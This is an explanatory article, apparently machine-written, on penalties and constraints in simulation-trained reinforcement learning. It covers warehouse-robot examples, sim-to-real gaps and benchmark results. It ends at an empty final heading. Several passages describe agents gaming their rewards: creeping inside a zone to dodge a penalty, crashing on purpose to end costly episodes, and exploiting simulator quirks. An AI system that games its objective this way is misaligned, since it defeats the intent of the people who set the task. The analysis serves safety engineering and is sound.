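# Safety penalties in simulated reinforcement learning and the hazards simulators leave out

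## Training in simulation and the three places a hazard can be missing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers use it to build controllers for robots, vehicles and software, and they often train them in a simulator, an artificial version of the place where the program will later work. Dangerous acts in a simulator hurt nobody, so designers subtract a number from the score when they occur, and the program learns to avoid whatever triggers the subtraction. The real workplace also contains dangers that designers didn't simulate or didn't penalize, and training gives the program no reason to avoid those.

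### The vocabulary, with a warehouse robot

Suppose a wheeled robot carries bins from storage racks to a packing station in a warehouse where people also work. The *agent* is the program that decides what the robot does. The *state* of the warehouse at any moment includes the robot's position, speed and load, and the location of every rack, forklift and person. The agent receives only part of this information, as *observations*: distances from a laser scanner, the wheel speeds and the battery level. It then chooses an *act*, such as a speed and a steering angle. The warehouse passes into a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened by rules the designers set in advance. They might set +10 for a delivered bin, −0.01 for each tenth of a second that passes and −100 for a collision. A *penalty* is a negative reward for an unsafe event, such as the −100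 for a collision. The *policy* is the rule that picks an act in each situation, and the agent learns by adjusting that rule to collect as much reward as possible.

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, use the standard formal version of this set-up, the Markov decision process. It has five parts: the set of states, the set of acts, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an act, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The transition function is what engineers call the *dynamics*. A policy π has the value

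J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. With γ = 0.99, a delivery worth 10 that lies a hundred steps ahead counts for about 3.7 now. Danger has no symbol of its own in this expression. It shapes the policy only by way of some r, and only if the dynamics ever bring the dangerous event about. (A common variant counts unsafe events separately and caps their number, but it too counts only the events on its list.)

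### Why the errors happen in a simulator

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes during training. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that exploration means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well, and that the usual methods either choose actions at random or treat unfamiliar ones optimistically. Neither method is designed to avoid danger. A robot trained this way in a real warehouse would drive into racks and people until it had accumulated enough penalties to change its policy.

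In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), several agents learned a driving task entirely inside a learned simulator, so they never entered an unsafe state in the actual task environment while learning. An agent that learned directly in that environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe, before it drove well. That environment was itself a computer benchmark, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many unsafe steps a physical vehicle would take while learning, though 50,000 would be a great many.

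Speed is the other reason to train in simulation. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, describe simulated experience as often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to gather than experience in the workplace. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. Even in real time, four thousand simulated robots gather as much experience in one hour as one physical robot would in five and a half months of continuous work. A simulator, unlike a warehouse, can also repeat a situation exactly, so two policies can be compared fairly.

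Industrial robots are already trained in simulation. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) evaluates a navigation system for industrial mobile robots, trained by reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's simulation framework. The paper also notes that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results on a physical robot, because the simulator only approximates camera images, object motion and sensor errors. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the *sim-to-real gap*.

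### The reality gap in the 1990s

Researchers studied this problem before it had its current name. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990) used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the better performers of the last round, to learn tactical decision rules in a simple flight simulator. Some of their experiments examined what happens when the simulation used for learning differs from the environment used for the final test.

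Roboticists who evolved controllers in the same way soon argued about whether simulation was worth the trouble. Rodney Brooks thought it "a near certainty" that programs which worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in the mid-1990s in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across, and fitted its equations to measurements from the real machine. In the simulator they evolved small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. They evolved networks for each task with no random noise on the simulated sensors and motors, with as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and with double that amount. They ran each combination five times, for thirty runs in all. Then they loaded the networks onto the real robot and gave each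 a score out of ten for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Driving towards the lamp | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are averages of five subjective judgements by the experimenters themselves, so the decimals deserve little weight. The individual failures are more informative. In simulation, one network evolved without noise could circle the arena indefinitely by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit. It then ran into things because the network made no use of the sensors on one side. A network from the double-noise runs needed the surplus noise to push its sensor readings over a threshold. Without that noise, the real robot jittered on the spot and sometimes backed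 into the wall behind it. Both networks had scored well by relying on something true only of the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same pattern in current systems and warn that such policies can endanger people near the robot.

Jakobi and colleagues concluded that simulation could work for simple interactions between a robot and its surroundings, but expected their approach to become less feasible quite quickly as the interactions grew more complex. Twenty years later, Amodei and colleagues listed "simulated exploration" among the ways to keep learning agents from causing catastrophes. But they wrote that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because many complex situations "cannot be perfectly captured by a simulator".

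### Observations, dynamics, costs

Da and colleagues sort the causes of the sim-to-real gap by the part of the decision process they affect: observation, action, transition or reward. For hazards, three places are enough, because a fault in how the robot carries out an action, such as a motor that responds late, changes what follows the action and so can be counted under transition, or dynamics.

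A hazard is missing from the *observations* when the agent cannot perceive it. Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner sweeps a horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the floor, and a forklift in a side aisle has its forks raised across the robot's path at the height of its load. The scanner measures a clear aisle. Even if the simulator contained raised forks and subtracted 100 for hitting them, the blocked aisle and the empty one would produce the same readings, so a policy that used only those readings would have to treat them alike. Researchers call such a situation a blind spot. Jakobi and colleagues deliberately left the height of objects out of their simulator because it made no difference among the walls and cylinders of their arena, but the same omission in a warehouse simulator would hide the raised forks.

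The simulated sensor can also be better than the real one. Simulators typically model a laser scanner by tracing straight rays to the nearest surface. Aljalbout and colleagues note that this poorly reproduces how the strength of a real reflection depends on the material and the angle. An obstacle that every simulated scan detects may return almost no signal to the real scanner.

A hazard can be missing from the simulator's *dynamics*, which determine what happens next. Suppose the simulator gives the whole floor the grip of dry concrete. A braking robot needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration of gravity. At two metres per second and μ = 0.6, that distance is 34 centimetres, so a policy that brakes half a metre before a crossing stops in time in every simulated run. On a film of spilled oil with μ = 0.15, the robot needs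 1.36 metres and slides most of a metre into the crossing. The scanner may have detected the worker standing there, and the designers may have set a heavy penalty for hitting her, but the policy never encountered such a slide in training.

Such omissions are common. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators typically ignore debris and changes in surface friction or reduce them to simple random noise, seldom model batteries, and represent people as simplified figures with predefined movements. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, criticize existing warehouse simulators for often leaving out random failures in execution and differences in how robot types move. In the simulator of *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026), a robot automatically receives a finished part when it reaches the machine holding it. This shortcut is sensible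 for a study of navigation in which the robots' arms played no role, but it means that simulated robots never drop parts in the aisles.

Measuring a simulator's overall accuracy will not reliably expose such gaps. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as the average difference between the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next, taken over the states and actions that occur in reality. If the difference is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, a hazard that changes the outcome of one step in a million adds at most a millionth to the average, so a simulator can score very well and still omit an event that injures someone.

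A hazard can also be missing from the *costs*. The robot often has to wait for a free place at the packing station, and the nearest open floor is in front of a fire exit. The exit is on the robot's map, and the simulated robot parks there exactly as the real one would, but there is no penalty for blocking the exit because nobody thought to add one. Parking there saves a little time on every delivery, so a policy trained to maximize reward will learn to do it. With a more realistic simulator, the policy would learn the same habit, perhaps faster.

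Collisions are an easier case than fire exits, as the Khepera experiment shows. Jakobi and colleagues began with a scoring formula that penalised a robot for getting close to objects, then dropped that term. They found that a robot had to avoid objects anyway to go fast and straight in a cluttered arena. A penalty is unnecessary only where the harm also interferes with the task, and blocking a fire exit does not slow deliveries. Similarly, in the driving benchmark, the agent that learned in the task environment reached the best score but still drove on the grass some of the time, because its reward was for a high score and did not specifically penalise grass. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, adds that researchers usually build simulated worlds with little besides walls and the objects of the task, so damage to anything important is often "impossible by definition".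 In those worlds, there is no such damage to penalise.

A hazard can be missing from more than one place, and fixing one may leave the others. If engineers add oil patches to the simulator but no sensor that detects oil, the policy can only slow down before every crossing or accept an occasional slide. Formal guarantees can also cover one gap and leave another. The method of Tangri and Calliess tests a simulator-trained policy against data from the real workplace, and its guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulated dynamics are. Their mathematical model lets the simulator differ from the world in its dynamics and starting states, but the costs are the same in both, so neither penalizes an event that no one listed as a cost.

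### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

Researchers use "safe reinforcement learning" to mean both preventing harm while an agent learns and preventing harm once its policy is deployed. Simulation largely solves the first problem, because the agent's mistakes there harm nothing real. The problem returns if the agent keeps learning on the real machine. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this situation, where each action is partly an experiment and may end in catastrophic failure as long as the agent is uncertain about the dynamics.

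A policy that keeps within its safety limit in simulation can exceed it in production. Tangri and Calliess consider this most dangerous where the policy has to be safe from its first contact with the real environment. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduces the number of falls that simulated walking robots suffer while they learn, but warns that fewer falls in simulation "is not a real-world safety guarantee". If a robot completes a million simulated deliveries without a penalty, this shows that its policy avoids the listed events under the modelled physics and with the simulated sensors. The robot could still have blocked a fire exit in half of those deliveries if the penalty did not cover it.

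A real robot's safety mechanisms can also be new to a policy trained in simulation. Engineers commonly give real robots virtual walls they may not cross, or a routine that stops them gently when the radio link drops out. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that simulators commonly lack the walls and almost never model the stopping routine, so a policy may fail to respond properly when one of these mechanisms activates.

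An agent that learned in the real warehouse would have hit the forks and slid on the oil, and somebody would have complained when it blocked the fire exit. These errors would have done damage, but the designers would also have learned from them about hazards missing from the simulator. Training in simulation prevents the damage but also removes this source of information. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning about danger in simulation and then acting more conservatively in the real world. This helps with the oil, because a slower robot stops sooner, but not with the fire exit, because a cautious robot is as likely to block it as a fast one.

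## How hazards are written into a simulator as penalties

Suppose the designers want to train the warehouse robot to stop waiting in front of the fire exit. They have to define the event, write code that detects it in the simulator, assign it a numerical penalty, and decide whether it ends the *episode*, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Their choices at each step change what the policy learns.

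### From a complaint to a penalty

A person understands "blocking the fire exit", but a simulator needs a test that is true or false at every step. The designers could mark a rectangle on the floor in front of the door and report an event whenever the robot's outline overlaps it, but that would also catch a robot driving past. If they require the robot to be standing still, a policy that creeps back and forth inside the rectangle at a centimetre per second will escape the penalty, and training may well produce that policy, because the robot loses almost no reward by creeping. Reporting an event after ten seconds inside the rectangle, moving or not, works better, though the robot can still block the exit for nine seconds without a penalty.

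Penalties in published benchmarks can also miss harms they are meant to cover. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six safety tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. In one, the agent fires rockets at fast-moving enemies while neutral characters wander nearby. The paper's overview describes a penalty for harming neutral characters, but its formula counts only their deaths. On the easiest level these characters start with 60 health points, so under the formula a rocket that leaves one of them with a single point incurs no penalty.

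Detectors also report events that are not the policy's fault. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed their driving policy's infractions on three public benchmarks. On CARLA, they attributed 16% of infractions to imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and in 41.7% of those collisions the vehicle was already touching something, typically a pedestrian, when the scenario began. The developers were judging their own system and were likely somewhat generous, but the policy cannot have caused contact that existed before it acted. Using such a detector in training would penalize the policy for events it could not prevent.

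The size of each penalty implies an exchange rate between harms. In a HASARD task where the agent shoots explosive barrels, the penalty is the number of neutral creatures killed plus 0.04 for each point of health the agent loses, so killing one creature counts as much as losing 25 points of health. In another task, a descent into a cave, a fall of up to 96 units carries no penalty, and each further unit is penalized by a tenth of a health point. Designers can set very different penalties for the same activity, such as driving. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as much as hitting another vehicle, while the nuPlan benchmark ignores red lights and penalizes hard braking.

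A penalty also has less influence on training the longer it comes after the act that caused it. A robot that blocks an exit causes harm when there is a fire, perhaps long after it parked there. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives three hundred steps after an act is worth only about 5 at the time of the act. Designers therefore usually penalize an early sign of danger, such as parking in front of the exit, and accept that most of the parking they penalize would have hurt nobody.

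*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) explains that GPUDrive, a driving simulator, can respond to a collision by ignoring it, stopping the vehicle or removing the vehicle. If the simulator ignores collisions, a vehicle can hit something and still collect its reward for reaching the goal, so the paper recommends a penalty. Removal needs no explicit penalty because the vehicle forfeits its future reward. This works only if the agent would have gained reward overall by continuing. If every further step brings a net penalty, removal spares the agent those penalties, and designers can end up rewarding crashes.

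### Lists in use

Safety Gym, a set of simulated test environments that OpenAI researchers released in 2019, has one of the best-known lists. Its makers, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated robot a task, such as driving to a goal or pushing a box, and surrounded it with five kinds of things to avoid:

- *Hazards* are circles painted on the floor that the robot must not enter. They offer no physical resistance.
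- *Vases* are small blocks that stand for fragile objects. Touching or moving one counts as unsafe.
- *Pillars* are rigid obstacles that the robot must not touch.
- *Buttons* are unsafe to press unless they are the current goal.
- *Gremlins* are moving objects, and the robot has to stay out of their way.

By default, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. The experiments use a single signal for all five kinds of unsafe contact, so nudging a vase incurs the same cost as striking a gremlin, and striking both at once incurs no more than striking one. A robot that sits in a painted circle for 25 steps incurs the same cost as one that brushes a different vase on each of 25 steps. The contacts that count as unsafe also vary between environments. The easier version of the goal task contains a vase that the robot may hit without penalty.

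Driving simulators use longer, more realistic lists of penalties. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their policy in a simulator called GIGAFLOW by *self-play*, in which one policy controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and learns from all their experiences. The reward has terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, and staying centred and aligned in the lane. It also has penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

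The simulator draws the weight on each term at random for every road user, rather than keeping it fixed, and gives the weights to the policy. As a result, some simulated drivers are cautious, others are likely to run traffic lights, and a few will drive against the flow of traffic. After training, an operator can choose a driving style by setting the weights. For example, lowering the weight on red lights makes the policy more likely to run them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) calls the approach highly effective but points out that designers now have to search for a good range to draw each penalty from instead of tuning the penalty itself.

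A full training run covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days. The trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of about 829,000 vehicle kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. The comparison favours the policy, because for this test the team reduced the simulated noise and gave every road user weights that put safety first. They say nobody can make claims about physical roads until someone transfers such a policy to reality. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the approach in different software, aimed at deployment in the city of Tartu, but its models did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance.

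Language models can also write reward terms. DrEureka, a 2024 system by Ma, Liang and colleagues, used GPT-4 to write the reward function for a four-legged robot that would learn to walk in simulation and then walk on real ground. The researchers told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a physical robot, and asked for a steady torso, smooth leg movements and joints that stay clear of their limits. GPT-4 wrote the code to detect each hazard and chose the numerical values, but people still specified the hazards, all of which concerned the robot's own body.

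### How large the penalty has to be

The simplest way to combine a task with a list of unsafe events is to subtract. Write J_r(π) for the expected reward of policy π from the task alone and J_c(π) for the expected number of unsafe events. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

J_r(π) − w · J_c(π)

where w is the penalty for one event.

Let the warehouse robot choose between two routes to the packing station. Each step costs 1. The short route takes 10 steps and carries a 0.1 chance of one collision, after which the robot carries on. The long route takes 16 steps and carries no risk. With a penalty w, the routes are worth

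short route: −10 − 0.1w
long route: −16

The long route scores higher when 0.1w exceeds 6, so the penalty w must be greater than 60. With a penalty of 50, a collision counts fifty times as much as a step, but the robot still takes the short route on every trip.

Now suppose theXchance of a collision is wrongly set to 0.02 in the simulator. The short route is then worth −10 − 0.02w, so the penalty must exceed 300 to make the long route better. A designer who calculated a penalty of 60 from the true risk and raised it to 100 as a margin would train a policy that takes the short route, because that route scores −12 in the simulator and the long route scores −16. In the real warehouse, that policy has a collision on one trip in ten.

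The required penalty is the 6 extra steps divided by the simulated chance of a collision. At a chance of 0.001, it is 6,000. If collisions can't happen in the simulator, no penalty is large enough. A designer who knows that the simulator understates a risk fivefold can multiply the penalty by five, but that requires an estimate of the real risk from outside the simulator.

### Crashing on purpose

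The calculation changes if a collision ends the episode. If the short route is closed and a rack stands two steps from the start, the robot can either drive into the rack, which is worth −2 − w, or deliver the bin by the 16-step route, which is worth −16. For any penalty w below 14, the best policy is to crash, because crashing saves 14 steps. If the short route stays open and collisions on it still don't end the episode, the threshold drops to about 8.9, because the short route is a better alternative to crashing than the long one. A reward of 20 for a completed delivery would also solve the problem here. The long route would then be worth 4, which is better than crashing at any penalty.

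Designers can't list every route through a real simulator, so they would like a rule for setting a penalty that is certain to be large enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) propose one in *ROSARL* for tasks in which an unsafe event ends the episode. The rule depends on two properties of the environment.

The *diameter*, D, measures how long an episode can last. Take any policy that is sure to finish eventually, well or badly, and any starting point, and work out the expected number of steps to the end. D is the largest such number. The *controllability*, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Take two different policies and find the starting point at which their chances of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. It is 1 in a fully predictable environment and falls towards 0 as chance takes over. If R_MIN and R_MAX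 are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step, the penalty is

(R_MAX − R_MIN) · D / C

or the size of R_MIN, if that is larger.

In the example with the rack, D is 16, C is 1, and a step earns between −1 and 0 if arrival at the goal itself earns 0. The formula gives a penalty of 16, but the example needs only a little over 14. If the short route is reopened, with a 0.1 chance of a collision that ends the episode on the last step, two of the policies differ by only 0.1 in their chance of a safe ending. C is then 0.1 and the formula gives 160, although anything over 60 would keep the robot off the short route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues present their figure as an exact boundary, below which the best policy is unsafe. The two examples contradict that claim, but the figure is still useful as a sufficient penalty. It also correctly increases for long tasks, where a crash avoids more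 steps with negative reward, and for unpredictable tasks, where the safe choice improves the odds only a little.

Computing D and C directly would require knowledge of every policy, so the paper replaces them with a running estimate. As it learns, the agent records the best and worst rewards it has received and the best and worst values it has predicted for any situation. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the worst value minus the best one. In a small grid world with a patch of lava, where random slips sometimes overrode the agent's moves, the estimated penalty grew as slips became more frequent. In a second test, a harder version of a Safety Gym task, any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The standard algorithms tested there, including two with a cost limit of zero, learned to rush to the goal and often collided. The agent with the estimated penalty failed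 far less often but collected less reward.

The method has limits that matter in a warehouse. It covers only events that end the episode, so it misses hazards such as parking in front of a fire exit. It also treats every unsafe ending as maximally bad, although the paper notes that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby and suggests scaling the penalty down for lesser harms. The agent estimates its penalty from simulated experience, so any error in the simulated risk carries over into the penalty.

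### The harm of a penalty that is too large

Since a penalty that is too small fails so badly, the obvious precaution is to make it very large. In theory this does no harm in the two-route example, because the long route is best whether the penalty is 61 or a million.

But the policy has to be learned, and an untrained policy acts almost at random. Suppose an untrained robot earns a reward of 10 per delivery, reaches the packing station on one try in fifty, and hits something on every second try. With a collision penalty of 100, an average try gains 0.2 from deliveries and loses 50 from collisions. Standing still scores 0, so early training pushes the policy towards it, and the robot never discovers that it could learn to deliver bins safely. Ray and colleagues warn that too severe a penalty may keep an agent from learning anything. In the lava world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the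 penalty between 0 and 5. Small penalties left the policy unsafe, and large ones slowed learning.

HASARD has the clearest numbers. It trained agents on the reward minus the cost, with the cost multiplied by one of four weights. The table gives average reward and cost for two of the six tasks. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids poisonous ones. In Precipice Plunge, it descends into the cave.

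| Weight on cost | Remedy Rush: reward | Remedy Rush: cost | Precipice Plunge: reward | Precipice Plunge: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 94.94 | 50.49 | 609.65 | 408.35 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 | 23.06 | 441.61 | 399.14 |
| 1.0 | 18.30 | 6.03 | 196.93 | 2.29 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 203.46 | 1.20 |

In Remedy Rush, an agent trained with a weight of 2 touched almost no poison but collected nothing. In Precipice Plunge, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 barely changed the damage, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 nearly eliminated it. That looks like the two-route example, in which the policy stays the same until the penalty passes a threshold and then changes completely. The pattern across weights is more trustworthy than any single entry in this table, because elsewhere in the same paper an agent that ignores penalties altogether earns only 50.78 in Remedy Rush, which is hard to reconcile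 with 94.94 for a penalized agent.

Severe consequences have the same effect when they come from the simulator's rules. In a variant of HASARD, any violation either ends the episode or brings a drastic penalty, such as losing everything the agent has collected. In most of the tasks, agents that took costs into account earned almost no reward. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to consequences severe enough to deter exploration. The exception was the cave task, where an agent trained under a cost limit learned to climb down without a damaging fall and earned a reward of 194.4. An agent that ignored costs earned 38.4 because its first leap ended the episode.

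Gradually increasing the difficulty during training can help. In Remedy Rush, agents that trained for 100 million steps on each of three difficulty levels collected a reward of 18.82 on the hardest level, compared with 6.65 for agents that spent all 300 million steps there, and the two groups had similar safety costs.

### A limit in place of a price

A warehouse manager is unlikely to know what a collision is worth in robot steps, but may well know how many collisions per thousand trips the company will tolerate. The *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, takes that second kind of number. It adds a cost function to the ordinary decision process, separate from the reward, and a limit d. The best policy is the one that solves

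maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

With several kinds of unsafe event, each can have its own cost and its own limit.

In the first version of the two routes, the short route has a 0.1 chance of a collision that doesn't end the run. If the limit is 0.05 expected collisions per trip, always taking the short route breaks it, while always taking the long route satisfies it with room to spare. The best policy within the limit picks between the routes at random with equal probability, which gives exactly 0.05 expected collisions and 13 steps on average. No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy, because the short route scores higher at any penalty below 60 and the long route scores higher at any penalty above it. At exactly 60, both routes and every mixture of them score the same.

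The tie at 60 is where the two formulations meet. The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to fold the limit into the objective with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · ( J_c(π) − d )

For any fixed λ this is the penalty formula with w = λ, plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. The difference is that the algorithm sets λ itself. It searches for the policy that makes L as large as possible and for the λ, zero or above, that makes L as small as possible. In practice it raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is under:

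λ ← max( 0, λ + η · ( J_c(π) − d ) )

with a step size η. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 100. The policy takes the short route and exceeds the limit by 0.05, so λ rises by 5 per update. After twelve updates it reaches 60, and after a thirteenth the policy switches to the long route. Now the policy is 0.05 under the limit and λ falls again. It keeps swinging around 60, and the robot alternates between the routes. The final value also has a practical meaning. It is the price of the limit, since each extra hundredth of an expected collision that the manager allows would save 0.6 steps per trip.

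Ray and colleagues proposed the constrained Markov decision process as the standard way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning. They argued that designers cannot check in advance whether a penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety, and that a fixed penalty does not account for what happens during training. They also expected a separate cost function to carry over between tasks better than a reward function would. For example, a cost for striking a human is equally relevant whatever a robot assembles. They acknowledged the main criticism, which is that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints may only move the problem from one function to the other. If the designer leaves out a hazard, there is no cost to limit. Some researchers avoid listing hazards by penalizing disagreement among learned models, or any large change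 to the surroundings.

A limit also depends on the simulator's physics, and the resulting errors may be harder to notice than those from a penalty. If the simulated chance of a collision is set back to 0.02, the short route produces 0.02 expected collisions per trip, well under the limit of 0.05, so λ falls to 0 and the policy takes the short route on every trip. The training log shows the policy comfortably meeting its safety requirement, but in the warehouse it has 0.1 expected collisions per trip, twice the limit.

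### What the benchmarks found

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments in 2019. Two were plain PPO and TRPO, standard algorithms that improve a policy in small, controlled steps and ignore costs. Two others added a Lagrange multiplier to these. The fifth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), calculates a new penalty coefficient at every update. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The table gives results relative to plain PPO, which scores 1 throughout.

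| Algorithm | Reward | Cost in excess of the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

On average, the multiplier removed about 98% of the excess cost, but also two-thirds to three-quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but was still well over the limit, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found the reverse. Results varied widely between robots. On a simple robot that slides on a plane, TRPO with a multiplier kept 57% of plain PPO's reward. On a four-legged robot, it kept 5%, and PPO with a multiplier kept nothing. Both versions exceeded the limit only slightly on the four-legged robot, but that is a weak safety result when the robot never learns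 its task. The team used three random seeds per environment and tuned the algorithms by hand, so small differences between the rows mean little.

HASARD repeated the comparison six years later with agents that learned from camera images. The table shows results for the easiest level. The last two columns show a version of PPO that adjusts the penalty with a *PID controller*, which is also used in cruise control to hold a car at its set speed. The controller responds to the current excess over the limit, the excess that has built up over time and how fast the excess is changing.

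| Task | PPO: reward | PPO: cost | Multiplier: reward | Multiplier: cost | PID: reward | PID: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armament Burden | 9.68 | 109.30 | 7.51 | 52.41 | 8.99 | 49.79 |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.64 | 172.93 | 42.40 | 52.00 | 45.23 | 50.53 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.78 | 52.44 | 36.37 | 5.25 | 38.19 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.61 | 41.06 | 29.09 | 5.61 | 43.27 | 5.03 |
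| Precipice Plunge | 243.42 | 475.62 | 147.24 | 44.96 | 231.53 | 43.91 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.67 | 14.28 | 21.49 | 5.62 | 26.51 | 5.25 |

The PID version kept between 55% and 95% of the reward of the agent that ignored costs, and the plain multiplier kept between 37% and 82%. These shares are higher than in 2019, but the tasks and limits differ, so the increase doesn't measure progress. Tomilin and colleagues report that the constant adjustment of the multiplier λ kept the agent from satisfying its limit consistently, just as the robot in the two-route example keeps switching. The PID controller damped these swings, and they judged it the most effective method they tried.

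### What an average limit permits

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average across episodes. A policy with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets Safety Gym's limit of 25. So does a policy that drives into a gremlin and stays against it for 25 steps in every episode. In the warehouse, a robot that causes 50 collisions in a thousand trips meets a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip.

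The average also doesn't reflect severity unless the cost does. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) measured the speed at which two versions of a driving policy hit something, which averaged 5.27 metres per second for one and 1.95 for the other. For vehicles of the same mass, the faster impact carries about seven times the energy, but a cost of 1 per collision would count both the same.

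Other kinds of limit are stricter. Ray and colleagues list several, including a cap on the probability that the total cost of an episode passes some level, a separate limit for every state, and a limit on the average cost of the worst episodes, known as the *conditional value at risk*. Suppose the manager in the two-route example uses this last kind and allows an average of at most 0.05 collisions per trip in the worst tenth of trips. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, it has a collision on a fraction 0.1q of all trips. Those trips all fall in the worst tenth, so the average there is q. The robot may therefore take the short route on at most one trip in twenty, compared with one in two under the ordinary limit.

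The natural limit for a hazard that is unacceptable at any frequency is zero. Benchmark results may explain why designers hesitate to set it. The zero-tolerance variant of HASARD mostly produced agents that did nothing, and in the ROSARL experiments, agents trained with the two constrained algorithms still collided often under a limit of zero.

### Why rare penalties teach little

A policy learns from a penalty only when the penalty occurs during training. Suppose the short route has a collision on one trip in a thousand, and the designers set the penalty at 9,000. The short route is then worth −19 on average and the long route −16, so the long route is better by 3. But the learning algorithm has to estimate these averages from individual trips. In a batch of 500 trips by the short route, there is a 61% chance of no collision, which makes the short route look better by 6, and a 30% chance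 of exactly one, which makes it look worse by 12. About 36,000 trips are needed before the true difference of 3 reaches twice the typical random error. A larger penalty reduces this number, but never below about 4,000, because it magnifies the noise along with the difference.

Common algorithms such as PPO train a second network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. They adjust the policy according to the *advantage*, the amount by which an action turned out better or worse than predicted. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that as driving improved, most of the data was ordinary traffic, such as cars following one another down a straight road. The critic predicted these stretches well, so the advantage was close to zero and the data barely changed the policy. The team therefore discarded up to 80% of the samples, those with the smallest advantages, and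 trained on the rest. This makes better use of the rare events that the simulator does produce, but the simulator must be fast enough to produce many of them. GIGAFLOW, the one they used, generates 7.2 million kilometres of driving per hour.

Imitation has a similar weakness. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes a policy that learned by copying recorded driving. It did not learn to slow down and steer around a vehicle braking ahead because its training data contained too few of the moments before such a stop. A version trained by self-play encountered these moments through its own driving and learned the manoeuvre.

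A policy that reliably avoids a hazard also stops receiving penalties for it, and PPO and similar algorithms discard the old experience that contained them. If later training for speed moves the policy back towards the hazard, only new accidents will correct it. Ray and colleagues conclude that standard algorithms without a store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", so the simulator has to keep producing those events.

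The driving behavior that a collision penalty produces depends partly on the other vehicles on the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compared two reward functions for driving policies trained by self-play for 100 billion steps. Both penalized collisions and had terms for reaching the goal and leaving the road, and one added terms for things like comfort and lane alignment. With either reward, the policies caused few collisions among vehicles that drove as they did, but they were not as safe in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following the car in front.

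## Why a list of hazards stays incomplete

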